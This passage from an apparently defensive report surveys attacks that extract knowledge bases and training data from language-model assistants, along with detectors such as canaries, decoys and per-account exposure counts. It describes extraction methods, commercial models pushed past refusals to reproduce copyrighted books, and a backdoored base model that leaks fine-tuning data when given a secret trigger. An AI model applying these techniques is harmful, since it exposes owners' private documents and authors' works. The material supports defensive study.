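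On computer science papers, IKEA's searches reached 51% of the collection, yet the substitute answered fewer than 2% of the questions. The gap may arise because a search can return ten documents while the answer uses a sentence from only one of them. Coverage counts all ten, so it can greatly overstate what an attacker learned. This explanation is more likely than Yao and colleagues' suggestion that the theft was concentrated in a limited region, which is hard to reconcile with searches that reached half of the documents.

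### How much RAGCrawler and SNAPRAG recovered

Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on samples of 1,000 documents from each of four collections, allowing up to 1,000 queries that each returned ten documents. Averaged over the collections and four answering models, RAGCrawler reached 66.8% coverage, against 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAGThief. Coverage would have exceeded 99.9% if each query had returned ten random documents, so repeated results greatly reduced the coverage of even a well-planned attack.

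With a larger query budget, RAGCrawler passed 90% coverage on three of the four collections, taking between 1,753 and 3,330 queries. On the COVID-19 papers, it had reached only 72.5% when the test stopped at 5,000 queries. Coverage of that collection after 1,000 queries was about 28% with five documents per query and more than 60% with twenty.

The attack costs little. Running the attacker's own model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection. The 1,000 queries would have added $20 at the price Yao and colleagues quote for one commercial search service.

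SNAPRAG, which prompts the assistant for copies, recovered a larger share of the collections as text. Coşğun and colleagues tested it on five assistants with 1,000 documents each, using 2,000 queries on three of them and 1,000 on the other two. They counted a document as recovered if the stolen version scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording was recovered in the same order. They repeated the test with Llama Guard 3, a general content-safety filter that can block a request or an answer.

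| Collection | Results per query | Queries for half, if random | Queries for half, measured | Recovered, no filter | Recovered, with filter | Queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 231 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 139 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 139 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 papers | 10 | 69 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
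| Scientific papers | 10 | 69 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

The third column comes from the coverage formula, and the fourth gives the results without the filter. SNAPRAG needed three to seven times as many queries as random retrieval would have. If that range also held for 20,000 chunks and five results per query, extracting half the collection would take roughly 8,000 to 19,000 queries. The same forty accounts would need 42 to 94 working days. Collections of 1,000 documents are too small to show whether the range holds for 20,000 chunks.

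Published results for the same attack can also differ widely. In tests by Yao and colleagues, RAGThief reached 13% of the COVID-19 papers and 5% of the scientific papers. Coşğun and colleagues set up two of their assistants to reproduce those tests, and RAGThief reached 86% and 79%. The two teams used different software for the attack, which probably explains much of the gap. Defenders should not dismiss an attack because it did badly as a baseline in someone else's paper.

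### What single-request defences stop and what they cost

**Blocking queries.** A screening model works very well against an open request to copy. In one set of tests on financial documents, Zhang and colleagues found that screening cut the share of possible chunks extracted by the most productive attack from 57.5% to 0.2%. When they disguised the request to copy as a step in a harmless-looking task, the attack extracted 59.6% despite the same screening model.

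Studies conflict on whether screening stops extraction through natural questions. Zhang and colleagues' screening model reduced IKEA's yield from 13.6% to 0.3%, while Qi and colleagues found screening ineffective against IKEA. A detector that Yao and colleagues tried flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries. The teams gave their detectors different instructions, and a strict enough detector can probably stop many natural questions. The tests measured how well detectors stopped attacks, but not how many legitimate questions a strict detector would refuse. If staff ask 5,000 questions a day, a detector that wrongly refuses 1% of them will block 50 legitimate questions daily.

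SNAPRAG's result on the Wikipedia collection shows that partial blocking achieves little. The filter blocked 816 of 2,000 queries, but the attack still recovered 50.7% of the collection with the remaining 1,184. That is about what it would have recovered by sending fewer queries with no filter, since it had needed 942 unfiltered queries to recover half. If a filter blocks 40.8% of queries at random, the attacker can make up for it by sending about 1.7 times as many. On the same collection, the filter barely affected RAGThief, which recovered 55.9% with it and 56.2% without it.

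The filter, which was not designed to detect extraction, mostly reacted to the subject matter. It labelled about half of the blocked Wikipedia requests as hate, probably because the retrieved passages discussed wars and persecuted groups. On the biomedical collection, four fifths of its classifications were for specialised advice. Historians and doctors asking honest questions would retrieve the same passages, so they could expect refusals too.

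Blocking is still worthwhile against crude attacks, and a long series of blocked requests from one account is useful evidence. But a query about the storage fault looks suspicious only when viewed alongside the hundreds of queries before it. Detecting it requires tracking accounts over time, using methods such as planted marker documents (canaries) and counts of the chunks each account has received.

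A similarity cut-off stops many machine-edited queries and takes almost no computation. Qi and colleagues found that cut-offs of 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly every attack, but raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 also made searches miss much more of the relevant material. This would most affect users who don't know a document's vocabulary, because their questions match it less closely.

Similarity cut-offs do not carry over from one embedding model to another. An owner can set one by taking a few hundred real questions, finding the chunk that answered each, and recording its similarity score. A cut-off just above the lowest 1% of those scores would lose about one answer in a hundred. If it also lets most nonsense queries through, it is not a useful defence for that store.

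**Instructions not to disclose.** An owner can give the model a standing instruction not to reveal raw or private text from the documents. This reduced copying in most of the benchmark's attacks, but not in IKEA. The defense depends on the model following the owner's instruction over the attacker's, so its effectiveness can change with every model update.

The instruction not to disclose private information can also conflict with the assistant's purpose. The sales employee who asks about the Brazilian distributor's discount wants a private figure from an internal document and has permission to see it. A model that follows the instruction strictly will refuse to answer, while one that makes an exception for the employee will also make it for an attacker who asks the same question. It makes more sense to forbid the model from copying whole passages than from disclosing private information.

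**Summarising** makes the model condense the retrieved text instead of repeating it. On the Vietnamese collection, this cut the overlap in wording from 99 to 13 for DGEA, while a similarity cut-off did not reduce it. With summarising, the searches still returned almost the same number of different chunks, so the attack would still be visible in a log of retrieved chunks.

Zhang and colleagues found that a summarising step also made answers less faithful to the documents, as judged by a language model. Across their tests, systems that used the retrieved text more accurately tended to leak more of it. Summaries suit general questions but are a poor choice for contracts, dosages and safety procedures, where users may need the exact words.

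Owners can also check the finished answer and block it if it overlaps too much with the retrieved chunks. When Zhang and colleagues added this check to the screening model, the yield of the disguised attack fell from 59.6% to 26.5%. *RAGLeak* (2026) notes that word-for-word copying is easy to catch this way, while paraphrasing avoids the check but may lose or alter details. It also presents an attack that avoids this trade-off by supplying the victim with a tampered model, which outputs retrieved documents in encoded form when a query contains a trigger. An overlap check can also block exact quotations that ordinary users ask for.

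Rewriting the entire collection in advance keeps the original wording out of every answer. When Qi and colleagues tested this on their two smaller collections, it reduced copying more than summarising did. They estimate that rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would cost $6,097 and take more than ten days. Every honest user would also read a paraphrase instead of the original text.

Rewriting each query takes far fewer resources, and some assistants do it to clarify questions and remove hostile instructions before searching, but it can help an attacker. On the four collections that Yao and colleagues used, it raised RAGCrawler's average coverage from 69% to 74%, because clearer questions produced better searches. RAGThief's coverage rose from 15% to 58%, because the rewriting removed the copying instruction that had been distorting its searches. Without that instruction, the answers may have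 revealed less of each document the searches reached.

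## Detecting knowledge-base extraction across many queries

An attacker who asks natural questions can get past most checks on single requests, but must still receive most of a collection's chunks to copy it. A record of the chunks each account has received can therefore reveal the copying, whatever the wording of the queries and answers.

### Counting the chunks each account receives

This method is called exposure accounting. The assistant's software already knows which chunks it puts into the model's prompt, so the monitor needs only their identifiers, the account and the time. A simple version keeps one bit per chunk for each account, as in the log for an embedding store, and adds a daily count of new chunks:

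1. When an account receives a chunk for the first time, the monitor sets the bit and adds one to the day's count.
2. Every night, the monitor works out the account's coverage and adds up the last seven daily counts.
3. It raises an alarm if the coverage or the weekly count is above the limit for that kind of account.

The two limits catch fast and slow attacks. A weekly limit of 500 new chunks would flag an attacker who was quickly copying a 20,000-chunk collection once they had 2.5% of it. An attacker who took only 100 new chunks a week would stay under that limit but would have 26% of the collection after a year, a share that even a long-serving help-desk worker may never reach.

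The number of new chunks is a better measure than their share of all results. Someone who asks one question about an unfamiliar subject gets 100% new chunks, and an attacker can lower the share by repeating old questions. The share also falls as the attacker's copy nears completion. In the RAGCrawler tests, about 93% of the results were repeats by the time the attack had reached two thirds of the collection.

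Most people return to the same topics, so their weekly counts should fall after the first few months. New employees, auditors and people writing training courses are likely exceptions. Nobody appears to have published figures on how quickly these counts grow for honest users of a deployed assistant, so owners have to measure this themselves.

Recording which chunks each account has received takes little storage. With 20,000 chunks and 10,000 accounts, storing one bit per chunk for each account takes 25 megabytes. With a million chunks, each account would need 125 kilobytes, so it makes more sense to store a list of the chunks received. A list of 300 four-byte identifiers takes 1.2 kilobytes. The monitor can calculate the joint coverage of several accounts by counting every chunk that at least one of them has received. Chunk identifiers should stay the same when the index is rebuilt, because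 otherwise every account's coverage returns to zero.

The idea is older than RAG. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, measured how much of a decision tree's input space each user had explored. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves using a series of tests, such as whether a person's income is above a certain amount. For each user and leaf, the monitor stored the lowest and highest value the user had sent for every input feature. These ranges define a box, and the monitor compared the volume of the user's boxes with the volume of the regions the leaves cover. For each user, it needed only two numbers per feature and leaf, however many queries the user sent.

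After each of ten simulated attackers had sent 1,000 queries, the monitor's extraction status was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for three working together and 69% for five. The simulation had no honest users, so it provides no false positive rate. The boxes can also overstate what a user has learned, because two queries at opposite corners of a leaf count as exploring all of it, a problem that counting chunks avoids.

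*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) suggests that an informed attacker could avoid this kind of monitor by exploring only a limited part of the input space. That may work well against a model, because a copy trained on some inputs can often handle others. It is much less useful against a knowledge base, where the attacker gets only the chunks they retrieve.

### Markers that reveal copying

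Exposure accounting needs some history before it can raise an alarm, but a canary can reveal copying in a single answer. A canary is a planted item with no use in normal work, so its appearance in an answer suggests misuse. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, which adds canaries to chunks before they reach the model.

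After each search, CanaryRAG inserts random strings of characters at the start of sentences in the retrieved chunks, leaving the stored documents unchanged. A model doesn't need these strings to answer an ordinary question, but it usually copies them when it copies a passage. CanaryRAG holds the answer back in short pieces and checks each piece together with the next, because a string can be split between them. If it finds one, it stops the answer.

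An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to omit them, or to encode its answer so that they no longer match. To catch this, CanaryRAG simultaneously sends the query to a second, smaller model, along with one of the chunks and an instruction to copy it, markers included. The second model should still be able to copy the chunk if the query is an ordinary question, so if too many markers are missing from the copy, the query probably contains an instruction to hide them.

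Xie and colleagues tested both checks on a medical assistant. In the two evasive attacks, the query also put the copying request after a harmless task to mislead the second model.

| Attack | Detected by the first check alone | Detected with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying request | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Request to omit the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Request to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

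The false positive rate was between 0.08% and 0.15% per query on three public datasets. At that rate, staff who ask 5,000 questions a day would have four to eight answers interrupted. Response times hardly changed because the two models run in parallel, but total computation rose to 1.9 times the original.

CanaryRAG also greatly reduced how much attackers recovered in up to 1,500 attempts, even though their accounts stayed open throughout the test. The *Pirates of the RAG* attack recovered 97.4% of the medical chunks without the defence and 1.6% with it. The highest recovery rate with the defence was 8.8%, for RAGThief on a Wikipedia collection.

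Blocking an account after one alarm would be harsh. At a false positive rate of 0.15%, about 14% of honest users would trigger at least one alarm in 100 queries. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking only after several alarms within a window. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest user triggers at least k alarms in W queries is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(W, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(W − i), summed from i = k to W

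where p is the false positive rate per query. Requiring three alarms in 100 queries reduces the chance from 14% to about 0.05%, or one user in 2,000. If p were 1% in real use, it would take six alarms to get a similar result.

The errors may not be independent, though. A lawyer who regularly asks for the exact wording of contract clauses could trigger a false alarm nearly every time. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate word-for-word quotation is mostly of public texts such as laws, which is a poor assumption for a contract assistant. The owner could leave markers out of documents that users may quote, but then CanaryRAG would not protect those documents.

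Paraphrasing is harder to detect. The disguised-output attack included instructions to paraphrase, which the second check can detect because they interfere with copying. But IKEA and RAGCrawler use ordinary questions without such instructions. The model answers in its own words, so the first check finds no markers, and nothing in the question stops the second model from copying the markers. Xie and colleagues exclude these attacks because they recover the original text poorly, and argue that targeted questions are an inefficient way to rebuild a collection.

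That doesn't much help an owner whose documents are valuable for their facts. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter eliminated copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could make three queries and adapt them to the answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. CanaryRAG is therefore best used alongside exposure accounting, which doesn't depend on the wording of answers.

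### Decoy documents

A decoy is a fake document that can reveal a thief even if the assistant paraphrases everything. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) explains that a decoy has no ordinary use, so any activity involving it is suspicious. In an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues, described in *WiP* (2024), students played bankers who could earn extra commission by improperly referring loans to a private lender. By making 20% of the loan requests fake, the researchers detected all the misused loans. A company could hardly make a fifth of its knowledge base fake, because staff would get false answers.

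*SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer decoys. A language model reads part of the collection and invents similar facts about things that don't exist, such as a fictitious drug. A secret key determines which facts to use, and the model turns them into documents in the style of the collection. If the owner later suspects that someone else's assistant contains the stolen collection, they can ask the assistant about the drug.

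Assistants without the decoys gave a matching answer at most 1% of the time, and Kwok and colleagues assumed 2% to be safe. At that rate, the chance of five or more matches in ten questions is less than one in a million. Decoys making up 0.1% of the documents were enough for a statistically significant result on all four test collections. The method also allows different decoys for different customers, which would help identify the source of a leak.

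SentinelRAG proves theft afterwards, but an owner could also use the decoys as a live alarm by logging who retrieves them. As a rough estimate, if an attacker received chunks at random from a collection of 20,000 with 20 decoys, they would have about a 64% chance of retrieving at least one decoy by the time they had 5% of the collection, and an 88% chance by 10%.

Real attacks would probably take longer to reach a decoy. Kwok and colleagues designed the decoys to be far from ordinary questions, so an attacker who asks ordinary questions will rarely retrieve them. One retrieval isn't proof of theft, because adding 50 decoys to 1,000 documents changed the search results for about 10% of legitimate queries. Several decoys reaching the same account would be much stronger evidence.

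Attackers could find decoys more easily if other answers mentioned them. Dai and Dong (2026) tested this idea against model copying in *Let Them Steal*. When a session looks suspicious, their system adds a sentence about an obscure topic to the answer. The attacker's software then sends a query about that topic and receives an answer that names more obscure topics, which uses up its query budget. RAGCrawler also builds questions from things named in earlier answers, so similar mentions might lead it to decoys. But Dai and Dong's suspicion score rises with long questions, words such as "explain" and long sessions, all of which are normal when doctors or analysts use a system for work.

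### Finding out whether one document is present

Volume limits can't stop someone who wants a single fact. A competitor can learn a Brazilian distributor's discount with one question, which may retrieve only one chunk. Sometimes the secret is that a document is in the collection, for example a patient's record or a complaint held by an investigations unit. Testing whether a collection contains a particular document is called membership inference.

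*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents MEntA, an attack that lets someone who has a copy of a document test whether it is in a knowledge base. A language model writes five detailed questions about different parts of the document, and the software adds a short summary to each so that the search will find the document if it is there. Another model checks whether any sentence in each answer follows logically from the document. An answer with such a sentence adds one point, and a refusal subtracts one. A high average suggests the document is present.

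The main measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a document in the collection scores higher than one outside it. Guessing would give 0.5. MEntA reached 0.991 on a collection of scientific papers with the model Phi-4. It identified 90.6% of the documents that were present while wrongly identifying 1% of those that were absent. With a much smaller model, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84. Each document cost a fraction of a cent to test.

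With three results per query, five queries return at most 15 chunks, or 0.075% of a 20,000-chunk collection. Any volume limit low enough to catch this would make the assistant unusable.

### Mirabel and its false alarms

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, tried to detect membership inference from the similarity scores that every search already computes. Their detector, Mirabel, looks for a query that is much closer to one document than to all the others. It assumes that a normal query's scores follow a normal distribution, in which case the highest score approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, the standard model for the largest of many random values. The threshold is

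τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n)

where n is the number of documents, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores without the highest one. The constant c is 2.97 for a nominal false positive rate of 5%. With 20,000 documents, the threshold is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean were 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.06, Mirabel would flag a query whose best match scored above 0.61.

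Mirabel then hides that document and lets the model answer from the others, because a refusal would tell the attacker that the document was there. Against an earlier attack that used natural questions, this defense reduced the attacker's average advantage over guessing from about 35 percentage points to 3.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel on the same three collections, using 1,000 honest queries and 1,000 attack queries for each where available. Mirabel flagged far more than the nominal 5% of honest queries.

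| Collection | MEntA queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Medical documents | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| Scientific papers | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| COVID-19 papers | 45.4% | 51.8% |

On the COVID-19 papers, Mirabel flagged honest queries more often than attacks. Nguyen and colleagues have an interest in showing that detectors miss their attack, but Choi and colleagues' results also suggest many false alarms. In one test on the medical documents, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, Mirabel caught every attack with a precision of 76.2%, so it must have flagged about 31% of the queries it should have let through.

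This is probably because a good search is supposed to produce one outstanding match. If a doctor asks about a treatment described in only one paper, that paper should score far above the rest. Hiding such a match can harm the answer. On one set of general questions, it cut the share of searches that found the right material in the top five from 22.2% to 17.2%.

By contrast, a language model that screened queries for signs of attack caught only 6% to 26% of MEntA's queries, while flagging between 3% and 15% of honest ones.

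### Benchmark questions and real users

There are no published results for any of the detectors described here on the live traffic of a working assistant. Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel's detection on 323, 500 and 50 honest queries from three search benchmarks. Xie and colleagues used public question sets for CanaryRAG, Kwok and colleagues used search benchmarks for SentinelRAG, and Dai and Dong used exam-style questions in medicine, finance and law. Kesarwani and colleagues simulated only attackers.

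Some benchmark questions came from real people, but as separate questions, so they don't show how one employee follows up on an answer, returns to a subject the next day or prepares for an audit. A detector that judges queries together has to recognise this behaviour as normal.

This weakness is common in the field. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on RAG defences and found that only 16 considered an attacker with authorised access. Only 11 let the attacker send many queries and adapt them to the answers. Since 92% of the papers reported improved protection, an owner should run any detector silently on the assistant's own traffic before letting it block users.

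### Watching individual documents

Sorting the exposure log by document also shows who has received each one and how often, which an account's total doesn't show. Fifteen chunks is an unremarkable total for an account, but five questions in ten minutes about a merger file that two lawyers normally use are worth investigating.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest responding to repeated retrieval of the same document with a further identity check, a temporary refusal or a less detailed answer. They haven't tested this, and honest users also ask several questions about one document. The measure therefore suits a small number of sensitive documents with few regular readers, and would work badly for the holiday policy. It would also miss the competitor who asks only once about the discount, unless it raised an alarm for every first-time reader.

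A stricter approach is to give each document a privacy budget. Liu and colleagues describe Private-RAG, which adds noise to answers and deducts from a document's budget each time a query uses it. When the budget runs out, the system permanently removes the document from searches. This limits what any number of queries can reveal about the document, but honest users also lose access to it, and popular documents are removed first. An attacker could also use up a document's budget deliberately.

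When even one fact from a document is sensitive, restricting who can retrieve the document protects it better than an alarm raised after the system has answered. The permission check needs to happen inside the search. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, a system that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. Enforcing permissions in the database stopped searches from returning other customers' documents. Xie and colleagues advise against putting highly confidential material, such as secret chemical processes, into any RAG system.

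## Recovering training data from a model's outputs

Permission checks protect a document in a knowledge base. If the company also trains a model on that document, the model may memorise passages and repeat them to anyone who can query it. The model does this without searching the knowledge base, so the system doesn't check the document's permissions or log any retrieved chunks.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

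Researchers usually test this by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. They commonly use 50 tokens as the opening and the next 50 as the target. In the simplest version, called greedy decoding, the model picks the most likely token at every step. This always produces the same continuation, so one attempt is enough.

Most services pick tokens partly at random, so a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens right and then went wrong, because the true next token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance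 of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 16.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% after six independent attempts and 90% after 13. Repeated attempts are most dangerous for data that an attacker can check for correctness, such as a card number.

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from one with 12 billion. With a practically unlimited number of random attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Luck explains very little of this, since the smaller model had at least a 90% chance of producing each of 4.4% of the training emails within 500,000 attempts, compared with only 0.3% of emails outside its training data.

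A model's owner can find p without making all these attempts. The model assigns a probability to every token, and multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens gives p in a single pass. The owner can therefore calculate p for each sensitive record before releasing the model. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to 50 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), and found that some open models had memorised whole books almost word for word.

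### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Attackers can extract training text without knowing how any passage starts. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated text freely with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected passages to which it assigned an unusually high probability compared with a second measure, such as another model's estimate. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were exact training text. One contained a person's name, address and phone number. Some memorised passages appeared in only one training document.

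Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check for memorised text by searching for each output in nine terabytes of web text. Their main target was gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02% of its output belonged to exact copies of 50 tokens or more. A repetitive request that made the model abandon its conversational style raised that rate about 150-fold. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information. They gave OpenAI 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing.

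The ordinary test, which gives a model the opening of a passage and checks whether it completes the rest, would have missed most of this leakage. When Nasr and colleagues gave the chatbot the openings of 1,000 passages it had already leaked, it completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model with less conversational training completed 75%. An owner should therefore test the version from before chat training as well as the finished assistant.

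### Whole books from commercial models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers' software had sent many altered versions of the request. The software then repeatedly sent requests to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

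The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The share recovered includes only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The cost covers the continuation requests.

| Model | Opening attempts | Continuation requests | Cost | Longest passage | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words | 76.8% |
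| Grok 3 | 1 | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues tested close to the worst case, mostly choosing books that an open model was known to have memorised, yet most of their runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still in copyright. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, which supports the view that the text of the other books came from training data. They used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety. Newer models have since replaced all four.

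GPT-4.1's low score is partly due to refusals. It stopped at the end of the first chapter, but sometimes accepted an identical request later. Starting again at each chapter also recovered more text. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the text.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four providers on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own app, though Ahmed and colleagues don't attribute this to their report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

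A company's contracts are much less likely than a bestseller to appear many times in a general model's training data. They are more exposed when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset, because private documents can make up that entire dataset.

### What fine-tuning exposes

Fine-tuning can also bring back text from a model's original training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, even when the fine-tuning had used only novels by an unrelated author. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little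 effect, so the copied text must have come mainly from the original training.

Those percentages need careful reading because they count every word in a matching run of five or more words and combine 100 attempts at each excerpt. When the fine-tuning and test books had different authors, only 5.6% of the matching text, or roughly 3% of an average book, was in runs of at least 50 words. The share was far higher for the most heavily memorised books, with GPT-4o reproducing 69% of *Coraline* in runs that long.

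Liu and colleagues also tested an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, at successive stages of training. The original version reproduced up to 92% of a book, and the chat version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the chat version raised the range to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so chat training had suppressed the text without removing it. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to check the outputs of customers' fine-tuned models too.

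The customer's own data is also at risk. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that studies of this risk often assume the attacker has the full parameters of both the original and the fine-tuned model, which a company running a private model would not share. The attack in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) requires only the ability to send questions, but the attacker is the maker of the original model. Before releasing the model, the maker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user questions from its training data. After a company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat questions from the company's data.

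In realistic tests with 5,000 private examples, this attack recovered up to 76.3% of the questions exactly, and 39.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The same instruction recovered 9.1%, or a few hundred questions, from an untampered copy.

Companies can't easily detect the tampering in advance. When the secret instruction was a nonsense phrase, a plain request for training questions recovered 6.2% of them from the tampered model and 4.6% from the clean one. The tampering did not lower scores on general benchmarks either. Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness to several popular training tools, which by default teach the model to predict the user's question as well as the answer. Training only on the answers should therefore remove much of the risk to the questions, though the model could still memorise the answers.

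Model developers also have curated data to protect. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models produced many examples close to those used to train them to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers then trained a model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It scored 60.5% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on the original data. The gap was larger on following instructions, where it scored 50.3% compared with 66.2%. The method requires control over the markers, which closed services normally don't give users. The results also suggest that distillation can pass on some of a model's training data along with its behaviour.

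### What drives memorisation and what reduces it

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more training text as they get larger, as passages appear more often in the data, and as the prompt includes more of the passage. Nasr and colleagues add that models trained for longer, relative to their size, tend to memorise more. Of these factors, a company can most easily control repetition, such as a customer's address that might appear in one contract but in hundreds of emails.

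*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models were fine-tuned on Enron emails, with some phone numbers repeated more often than others, and then prompted with the text that precedes each number. A model's owner could plant invented numbers in its own training data in the same way, to find out how many times a number can be repeated before the model outputs it.

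Deduplication removes repeated text before training. It takes little compute compared with training a model, but the results can be disappointing. Nasr and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with and without it, using a billion tokens of output from each.

| Model | Share of output copied from training data | Estimated number of memorised 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, original data | 0.453% | 4.37 million |
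| 1.4 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.578% | 4.15 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, original data | 0.548% | 6.76 million |
| 6.9 billion parameters, deduplicated | 0.596% | 6.76 million |

After deduplication, the estimated total fell by 5% for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger one, while both models copied slightly more often. Nasr and colleagues think the deduplication was too coarse. Removing identical documents doesn't remove a clause that appears in 300 different contracts, so a company should also look for passages repeated across documents.

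**Differentially private training** limits how much any one record can affect the model. At each training step, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that including a record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a model that never saw a certain phone number would output it once in a million attempts. With ε = 1, a model trained on the number would output it at most 2.7 times in a million. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million. If the number appears in ten records, the exponent is ten times as large, so deduplication makes this protection much stronger.

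Training with differential privacy is slower and produces a less capable model. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave this as the reason leading language models of the time did not use it. When Zhang and colleagues applied it against their tampered models, it reduced the leakage but often made the models substantially less useful. The loss depends on the dataset and on ε, so an owner needs to train with and without differential privacy and compare the two models on real tasks.

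Leaving sensitive records out of training is often simpler. For example, a distributor's discount changes and only some staff are allowed to see it, so it belongs in a knowledge base, where the company can update it and check permissions.

### Matching answers against protected text

An owner can also check each answer for training text before the user sees it. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes a way to do this with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set. The software applies several hash functions to every run of, say, 50 tokens in the protected text. Each function gives a position in a long row of bits, and the software sets the bit there to 1. It then applies the same functions to every 50-token run of an answer and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the run is not in the protected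 text. If all are 1, it probably is, and the model rewrites that part until the match disappears.

The filter never misses an exact copy, but it can raise a false alarm on any run it checks, and a 500-token answer contains 451 overlapping runs. With 10 bits for each protected run, the false positive rate is about 0.8% per run, so nearly every harmless answer of that length would trigger an alarm. With 30 bits, about one in 4,000 would, and the filter for a training set of 10 million tokens would take up only 37.5 megabytes.

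A suffix array, which is a sorted index of every position in the text, removes the remaining false alarms. Software can use it to find an exact phrase in a few dozen steps. Nasr and colleagues' index took 45 terabytes for nine terabytes of text. At that ratio, the 10 million tokens would need about 200 megabytes, so a company can easily index its own fine-tuning data.

The match length determines how often ordinary writing triggers the filter. Nasr and colleagues compared news articles with training data that predated them and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They doubled that length to set their 50-token standard. Licences, standard clauses and famous quotations will still match, so an owner needs a list of exceptions. The filter should also ignore text the user supplied, or it will block someone who pastes in a contract and asks for corrections.

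Checking outputs against an index can detect only the training data that the index contains. Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them, while their nine-terabyte index contained only 70. A company that indexes its complete fine-tuning set avoids this gap for its own data, but not for the data used to train the original model.

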